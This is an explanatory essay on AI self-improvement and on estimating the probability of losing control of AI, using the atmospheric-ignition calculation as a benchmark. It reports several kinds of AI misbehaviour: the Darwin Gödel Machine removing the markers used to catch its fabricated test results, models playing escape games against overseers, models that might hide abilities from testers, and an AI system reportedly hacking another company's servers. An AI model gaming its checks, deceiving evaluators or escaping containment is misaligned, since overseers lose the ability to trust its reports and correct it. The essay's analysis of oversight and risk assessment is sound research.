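In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile that could sustain a chain reaction. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by causing fissions. When k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies away. When k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. A pile is therefore safe when k is below 1, whereas air is safe from ignition when the safety factor in LA-602 is above 1.

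Fermi ran his pile at a k of 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. The doubling was that slow only because k would not have exceeded 1 without the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew all this beforehand. He had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and he used cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to keep it below that point until he was ready.

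For AI, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement results from putting one improvement back into research. Yudkowsky described three possibilities. If k is well below 1, improvement soon stalls. For example, if the return on work is only its natural logarithm, an AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units, and reinvesting that gain raises the return to 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, and people have some chance to react. If k is far above 1 and the gains return quickly, the result is a hard takeoff.

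He said he was not arguing by analogy that an AI would behave like uranium. He also pointed out that AI is harder to manage, because an AI that is trying to improve itself might look for a way around whatever is holding it back, while bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out.

### Returns to software research

Researchers have since replaced k with a quantity they can try to estimate. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI systems do all the research that improves AI software, and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. "Software" here covers everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and model design.

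Improving the software lets the same hardware do more research, but the easiest improvements tend to come first. The number r measures the balance between these effects. It is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort ever put into the field doubles.

One doubling of capability therefore takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, and each successive doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. By then the AI researchers are also twice as productive. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives the time that each doubling takes relative to the last:

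2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At r = 1.2, capability grows a thousandfold (ten doublings) in a little over six months. At r = 0.7, the same growth takes nearly four and a half years. The formula also implies that, at r = 1.2, capability becomes infinite after about nine months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as the software approached physical limits. Nobody knows how far off those limits are. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the distance to them as a separate parameter, since r determines whether progress accelerates and the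 limits determine how far it can go.

The month is only an illustration. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and that a very large workforce of AI systems doing the research might cut this to a month or two. Progress could therefore speed up sharply when AI takes over the research, even if it slows afterwards. With a first doubling of one month and an r of 0.7, capability would still grow about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

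### Estimates of r

If research gets harder at the same rate whether humans or AI systems do it, r for human research can be a guide to r for AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated r for programs that recognise images by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. According to Forethought, Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last if r were 0.8, and a third less time if r were 2.4.

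Epoch's central estimates of r for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most are above 1, but none is for the large language models that do AI research today. Forethought mentions a preliminary analysis by Epoch that suggests r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition. Forethought concludes that accelerating progress is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

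The agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it seems. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that it and the earlier Forethought paper both draw heavily on the same estimates. Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they used. If their computers improved at the same time, some of the progress came from the larger experiments those computers made possible, and the estimate of r for researchers alone is too high.

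### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests can take a lot of computing power. If the amount of hardware doesn't grow, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Suppose research output depends on computing power raised to the power 2/3 multiplied by labour raised to the power 1/3. With computing power fixed, doubling labour increases output by only 26 per cent, so r has to exceed 3 before progress accelerates. An r of 1.4 under this bottleneck has the same effect as an r of about 0.47 without it. A summary attached to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, uses the same weights and concludes that the bottleneck cuts returns about threefold, to below 1.

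In that formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but other formulas limit how much extra labour can help. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers one in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. With equal weights on computing power K and labour L, output in this kind of formula is (½K^−0.2 + ½L^−0.2)^−5. As L grows without limit, L^−0.2 approaches zero and output approaches 32 times K. A 30-fold limit rules out endless acceleration, but it still allows ten years of progress at today's rate to happen in four months.

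The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new training method halves that requirement, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments. Whether this is enough depends on how small the experiments can be. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. An AI with fixed hardware might therefore find many improvements for small models but few for large ones. However, developers whose computing power keeps growing have had little reason to look for methods that work without that growth, so past results may understate what a researcher with fixed hardware could find.

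In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the results were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and propose experiments such as randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets.

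### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Forethought's model describes what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI already contributes enough to make progress accelerate without more people or computing power. It concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

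Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is essentially r. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 per cent, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when the software becomes 1 per cent more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on a single scale. On this scale they estimate the third number at 6.5. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

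With those values, progress accelerates by itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two successive versions of Anthropic's AI model, differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the first to the second raised its research productivity by that much.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025, when AI did not clearly speed up engineers' work. The two models differ by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research depends on computing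 power as well as engineers.

But 9 per cent is an average, and the latest models may help more than earlier ones did. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Other technical workers reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, in a survey by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. A twofold gain over the last eight points would be 9 per cent a point.

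The threshold is uncertain too. The annual tripling in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. A 2026 Epoch estimate that covers every stage is tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent implied by the engineers' survey. If effort grew faster, as it may have done since AI agents began writing much of the code, the threshold would be higher than that 7 per cent. Two of the economists wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

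An acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

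*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a similar condition using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. This number is the gain that each improvement returns to research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

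In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that the threshold is near, and progress may look ordinary just after crossing it. The time needed to build each new system also limits the speed. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, the effect of a small extra gain cannot double in less than about ten months, however much the developer spends.

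Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements, and the other laboratory's improvements add 0.5. The combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Someone who assessed each laboratory separately would see its own improvements fade and miss the acceleration.

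### What present systems can improve

Some AI systems already modify their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one called the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They built it from a coding agent, which is a language model and the software that lets it read files, edit code and run tests. The agent proposed a change to that software, made it, then tried to solve a set of programming problems. The system archived the versions that worked and chose among them for the next round, so a version with a mediocre score could still lead to a better one.

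After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20 per cent. The system improved only the tools around its language model, which never changed. Like Eurisko's H59, it also cheated. When the researchers rewarded it for no longer making up the results of tests it had not run, one version removed the markers they used to detect this.

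Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) comes closer to improving the model. It uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores the new programs automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini therefore helped to speed up its own training, but doubling the training speed would take about 70 successive savings of 1 per cent.

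AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, and AI agents tend to do best at tasks that have one. METR tested agents on one such task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 to spend on computing.

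The AI agents METR tested found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to human work fell much less. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. Adding more robots of the same height would soon achieve nothing, but a taller robot could reach new fruit. The result therefore applies to these agents and does not establish a lasting limit on AI.

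### The laboratories' measures

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but nearly all are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check them. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its programming tool Claude Code. Both figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which also reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because a longer program is not necessarily a better one.

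A comparison of research decisions is more informative. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices of next steps with Claude's. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Choosing good next steps is closer to a researcher's work than writing code is, though it is still easier than deciding what to study.

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise after July came when staff gained access to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers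 find the agents useful, or expect to, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up the research.

Both companies also test their models on research tasks, with mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Test questions also differ from the problems that come up when a laboratory trains a real model.

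None of these measures establishes recursive self-improvement. For that, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a larger role for AI does not by itself demonstrate such a process. The most relevant measure is the pace of progress, and Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. This finding is also self-reported, but it runs against the company's interest in making its models look powerful.

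That finding is compatible with the fourfold gain its engineers described. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as in the bottleneck example, making it four times as productive increases output by only 59 per cent, so progress would be faster but less than twice as fast.

Studies from outside the companies also give a mixed picture. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human researchers' ideas. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. Trehan and Chopra found that the AI was weak both at judging what was worth pursuing and at carrying out the work. Four attempts are too few to give a success rate, but they revealed weaknesses that a count of lines of code would not.

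Forecasts of how soon this will change differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power (hardware and software combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. People with a strong record in forecasting gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, since an AI could build its successor without accelerating progress.

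### Where the comparison with ignition fails

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate the danger of ignition and still find that the air would not burn, because physics limited how fast nitrogen could release energy. But no conservation law limits how much one improvement in AI can contribute to the next. An assessor who likewise made the assumptions least favourable to safety (an r of 2.4 and no shortage of computing power) would conclude that AI progress accelerates.

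Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 per cent is below their central threshold of 15 per cent, but using a different published estimate of software progress lowers the threshold to below 9 per cent. Their estimate therefore cannot serve the same purpose as LA-602's upper bound.

The properties of nitrogen also stay the same from one bomb to the next, while r may change as research continues. It could fall as researchers use up the improvements available within one approach, and rise again when somebody discovers a new one. Estimates based on image recognition before 2023 may be little help in predicting either change.

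Falling short of the threshold is also less reassuring for AI than for the atmosphere, where the fire would go out. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software keeps the capability it has gained. Companies also keep adding computing power and people, so capability can continue to grow quickly without self-sustaining acceleration.

Unlike atmospheric ignition, acceleration would not be a catastrophe in itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that it would probably come first in narrow fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and it might have much less effect elsewhere. Faster progress could bring new medicines and materials, but it would also leave less time to build safeguards and to notice when they fail. The likelihood that people would lose control of the resulting systems has to be assessed separately, because it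 cannot be derived from r.

People assessing AI have one advantage over the physicists of 1945, who could not test ignition on a small part of the atmosphere. After building each new model, a laboratory can measure how much AI speeds up its research before it builds the next one. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The cheapest way they suggest to study the bottleneck is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

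## Estimating the probability of losing control of an AI system

Losing control of an AI system means no longer being able to correct or stop it. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (May 2025), Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of this, as physicists had calculated the danger of atmospheric ignition. He did not think it was enough for the companies to feel good about their systems, and he hoped that a figure agreed by several of them would create the political will for international safety rules.

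Engels, Baek and two colleagues, including Tegmark, named this probability the Compton constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They give Compton's own figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the limit that Buck reported, but don't use it in their calculations. The word "constant" is slightly misleading, since the probability must depend on what a system can do and how people supervise it.

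### From capability ratings to a success rate

The paper is about a plan for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. A weaker system that people trust would oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that went well, people would trust the stronger system and use it to oversee the next, and so on up to superintelligence.

Engels and colleagues tested how well a weaker system could do this by having language models compete in four games. In each game one model tried to get away with something and another, the overseer, tried to stop it. They scored the results with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. For each game, every model received one rating for its play as overseer (G) and another for its play as the opponent (H). The overseer's chance of winning is:

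1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, 24 per cent of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent of the time when it is 400 points behind.

They then related skill at each game to general ability, as measured by votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens again once the model can't play any better. The slope is how much skill a model gains from extra general ability, and it can differ between overseers and their opponents.

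They used these lines to calculate the chance that a whole chain of overseers would succeed, multiplying the chances at each link. Adding a link makes each gap smaller but creates another opportunity to fail. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer. If the game favours neither side, a single link succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two links succeed 6 per cent of the time. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a single link succeeds 50 per cent of the time and two links 58 per cent.

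With the best number of links, the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap in general ability was 9.4 per cent in the hardest game for overseers and 51.7 per cent in the easiest. The second figure is only slightly above the 50 per cent that an overseer in that game can achieve by guessing. The team's shorter online version, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that the success rate falls towards zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, presumably excluding the game in which guessing works.

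### Tegmark's 90 per cent

The Guardian reported that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, but it did not give his assumptions. The figure does not appear in the main text of the paper. It probably comes from the failure rates at a 400-point gap, which were between 86 and 91 per cent in three of the four games. If so, it depends on assumptions that most people reading a headline would not expect.

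The most important assumption is that the AI is trying to escape. The researchers instructed the models to try, so the failure rate is the probability of losing control if a system makes an attempt. Someone who thought there was a 1-in-10 chance of an attempt would have to lower the estimated probability of losing control from 90 per cent to 9 per cent. Other assumptions are that this kind of oversight is the only safeguard and that a single failure is permanent.

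The 400-point gap is also an assumption. The models listed in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the team had to extend their lines beyond what they had observed to reach a gap of 400. A real superintelligence might be much further ahead than that, in which case the 90 per cent would be too low if it were trying to escape.

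Engels and colleagues claim less than the headline suggests. They acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and they expect their method to yield an estimate of the Compton constant only after researchers apply it in more realistic settings. They also warn that failures at different links may not be independent, in which case multiplying their probabilities would be wrong.

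LA-602 was reassuring because it found that the atmosphere would not ignite even under pessimistic assumptions. A pessimistic calculation in which oversight of an AI system fails is much less informative. It is a good reason not to rely on that form of oversight alone, but it leaves the probability of losing control almost as uncertain as before.

The paper's point about repetition also holds outside the games. If each round of oversight has a probability p of failing permanently, the chance of keeping control through n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, that chance falls below half after 69 rounds, which would take 69 years at one round a year but less than six years at one a month. Building dangerous systems less often would therefore lower the risk over any given period, even if oversight did not improve.

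### Surveys and personal estimates

Most published figures are the opinions of individuals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Engels and colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the same company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who now runs an AI-risk non-profit, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

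These people were not all answering the same question. Engels and colleagues write that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, considers loss of control the default outcome of superintelligence. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* quotes him as giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI could end humanity within 30 years. Both reports can be right, because superintelligence might not arrive within 30 years, and humanity might survive losing control of it.

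Surveys include people who have not given an opinion in public, but the wording of the questions matters just as much. In *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, the blogger dw2 (2023) describes a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who had recently published on language technology. Of these, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. Researchers might have agreed with this wording whether they put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of current opinion.

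Personal estimates can establish that well-informed people do not consider the danger negligible, but not how large it is. A weather forecaster who announces a 10 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way.

Motives are also hard to judge. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* repeats the suspicion that frightening forecasts are meant to attract investors by advertising how powerful the technology is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives, denied that such predictions were a marketing stunt. His resignation makes a marketing motive less likely in his case. Companies that want to avoid regulation would instead have a reason to understate the probability.

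### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers began using probabilistic risk assessment widely during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear power and aviation industries later adopted it. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate the probability of each step. If a reactor's cooling pump has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the backup has a 1-in-100 chance of failing when it is needed, the reactor loses both about once in 100,000 years. This estimate holds only if the failures are independent, and it would be far too low if a flood could disable both pumps.

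*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment is harder for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts in the same way. Unlike a pump, an AI system might also look for and find a weakness that its assessors missed, and its developers may change its behaviour with further training after the assessment. It is also harder to justify the assumption that monitors fail independently, because a system that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive a second built from a similar model.

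The adapted method begins with the system's abilities, its knowledge and what it can reach, such as the internet or a company's files. Assessors trace how each of these might lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms to the abilities needed to cause them. They estimate probability and severity in broad bands, usually powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

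Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise figure, but the range widens quickly as the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. Suppose a route to catastrophe has four steps, and assessors put the probability of each, given the steps before it, between 1 and 10 per cent. The probability of the whole route is then between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. That range may still be useful for comparing routes or for finding the step where a safeguard would help most. Because the assessors have recorded their reasons, a critic can also dispute a particular step, which would be impossible if they had given only a single figure such as 10 per cent.

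The method covers only the routes to losing control that someone has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adding a generous allowance for the others, but the size of that allowance is a guess.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It has a main claim, such as "this training run will not lead to a loss of control", and more specific claims that together are meant to prove it. A developer might argue that the system cannot escape, that its controls would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the case is stronger if any one of them would be enough on its own. Giddings and Mangano arranged their arguments about black holes in much the same way.

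In a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe, whereas in a risk assessment, the assessors look for ways it might be dangerous. A safety case does not need to include a probability. LA-602 gave none, but it would still qualify as a safety case for atmospheric ignition.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an entire safety assessment may become invalid if its assumptions about a system's behaviour or safeguards fail, and that developers often do not write these assumptions down. One such assumption, that a test is isolated from the outside world, has already failed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026).

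If there is a 1-in-100 chance that a premise of a safety case is false, and a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe if it is, then by the formula for model uncertainty the overall risk is at least 1 in 10,000. A safety case for a system that could not do much damage even if every control failed would avoid this problem, but developers want to build very capable systems.

### What companies and governments do now

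AI companies mainly test what their systems can do. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting on its own. The highest of the four became the model's overall rating and determined whether OpenAI could release it. Nobody can convert a "high" rating into a probability of catastrophe without also knowing how likely the model is to use the ability and whether anything would stop it.

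Häggström thinks this kind of testing will stop working as systems improve. A finite number of tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet, and users of GPT-4 were still discovering new abilities months after its release. A capable enough model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework listed this among the abilities OpenAI could not yet test for. The testing may also be dangerous, since a model that is very good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers.

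His second objection is the most serious for any attempt to calculate a probability. The tests give evidence about a dangerous system only if the system does not deceive the people running them, and whether it would do so is part of what the tests are meant to find out. Calculations of the risk of atmospheric ignition did not have this problem, because air cannot deceive the people studying it.

Companies can also change their own rules. According to The Business Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds at which a model requires caution, then moved them as competition increased. In September 2026 Amodei warned, without giving a probability, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He called for a slower pace, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

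Governments have relied largely on outside experts. About 100 of them guided the second International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries and international organisations supported. The Korea Times reports its finding that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to allow a loss of control. It also calls the risk unusually ambiguous. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), the report notes that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible. Neither newspaper mentions a probability. The European Commission has hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators notice when a model begins to evade human oversight.

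A draft American bill that Anthropic supports does set numerical thresholds. Zeteo reports that regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It complains that this permits a model to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms acceptable. But the thresholds specify only how large a harm must be, not how likely. Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to 50 deaths, so a regulator would still have to judge the probability.

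None of these thresholds and findings, as reported, is a probability of existential catastrophe. Amodei and Hubinger have given figures, but as their own opinions. Tegmark has asked for companies to calculate a percentage and publish it with their reasoning, which goes well beyond these measures.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, and the physicists at Los Alamos could work from a well-tested theory. There have been no AI takeovers to count, and no theory predicts when people would lose control of a system. Readers may therefore mistake an expert's estimate of 10 per cent for a measurement when it is closer to intuition.

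*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, makes a similar complaint. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe, recommend looking closely at how a disaster would happen and at the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and call for less sweeping remedies than alarmed people propose. They still think that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, whether or not it ever acts on its own. They are in effect recommending a risk assessment, though they see little use in the probability it produces.

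Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that these estimates are unreliable has much more force against drastic policies than against an assessment. If Hinton's lower figure of 10 per cent were 10,000 times too high, the true probability would be 1 in 100,000. That is still far above the 1 in 11 billion at which a $5 million assessment becomes worth its cost, and above the 1 in 30 million that would justify delaying a $100 billion technology for three months. But a permanent ban on advanced AI would give up enormous benefits, so an error of that size could easily change whether the ban is justified.

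They could reply that the assessment might not work. If nobody knows how to investigate the danger, then d, the chance that an assessment would find a real danger and that people would heed it, may be close to zero. This is a better objection than the unreliability of p, and it is strongest against assessments that produce a single number. Tests for particular abilities and attempts to break out of a supposedly secure environment can find faults even if nobody can translate the results into a probability.

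*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the problem begins before anyone assigns probabilities, because nobody can list the events that need them. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. By contrast, many of the harms AI might cause have never happened, and nobody has imagined them. Insurers need to know how often an event will happen and how much it will cost each time, and they can't estimate either for a disaster nobody has thought of.

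Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Repeating the two-team process would gradually increase the range of dangers that people have considered. It might also calm some fears, since a catastrophe can seem less likely after someone has written down every step.

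Adding up the probabilities of the catastrophes on a list, allowing for overlap, gives the risk from those catastrophes alone, and any missing from the list can only increase the total. Even perfect estimates for every listed catastrophe would therefore give only a lower limit on the total risk, while somebody deciding whether a system is safe needs an upper limit.

The problem of listing every way to lose control of an AI system can be partly avoided, because people can define a loss of control without knowing every way it might happen. Similarly, a bank can define theft without knowing every method a thief might use, and can then limit how much money it keeps in the building. If a developer could show that a system had no access to anything it could use to cause a catastrophe, that would cover every route, including those nobody had imagined. This would be hard to show for a system that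 talks to millions of people, but it may be possible for a small model in a secure laboratory.

### How much risk would be acceptable

An estimated probability is useful to a regulator only if there is a limit to compare it with. Engels and colleagues cite American rules that require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year. If 400 reactors only just met this standard, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. People can accept that because core damage need not kill anyone, and even a severe accident leaves most of the world unaffected. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of human extinction, however, would mean 820,000 expected deaths a year.

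Proposed limits for existential risk differ widely. Kent's limit for colliders was about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that continued AI development causes extinction, because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. This limit, which he calls his Faust parameter, is 20 trillion times Kent's, although Kent's applies to a single year. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, considers even a 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover too high. According to The Irish Times, she expects most people to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is not worth such a risk.

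Testing could not confirm that a system met the stricter limits. By the statistical rule that applied to Eurisko's failures, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without an escape to be 95 per cent confident that the chance per trial was below 1 in 10,000. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the system would have to behave the same way in both.

Häggström approaches the limit by imagining a taxi ride in which a drawbridge starts to rise and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of your closest relatives. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a powerful new model has an even stronger duty to hold back, because far more people could die, and the executive neither knows the probability nor has asked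 them.

The story is persuasive about the number of people and about consent, but it makes the benefit very small. Advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, just as a passenger on the way to an emergency operation might tell the driver to jump. Häggström accepts that a new model could do much more good than saving five minutes in a taxi. He also accepts that some risks are too small to matter, and would not object to a model with a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

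He calculates that if the probability is one in a million, releasing a model would kill 8,000 people on average. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers have not settled how to handle tiny probabilities of vast losses. He has also stopped appealing to future generations, because he sees no need to discuss people a million years from now if AI might kill everyone by 2030.

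His conclusion that the present race is morally impermissible therefore depends on his judgement that the current risk is well above 10 per cent, not on tiny probabilities. He admits that others can dispute this estimate, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. That demand is reasonable even for someone who thinks his estimate is far too high, provided that developers have a feasible way to meet it.

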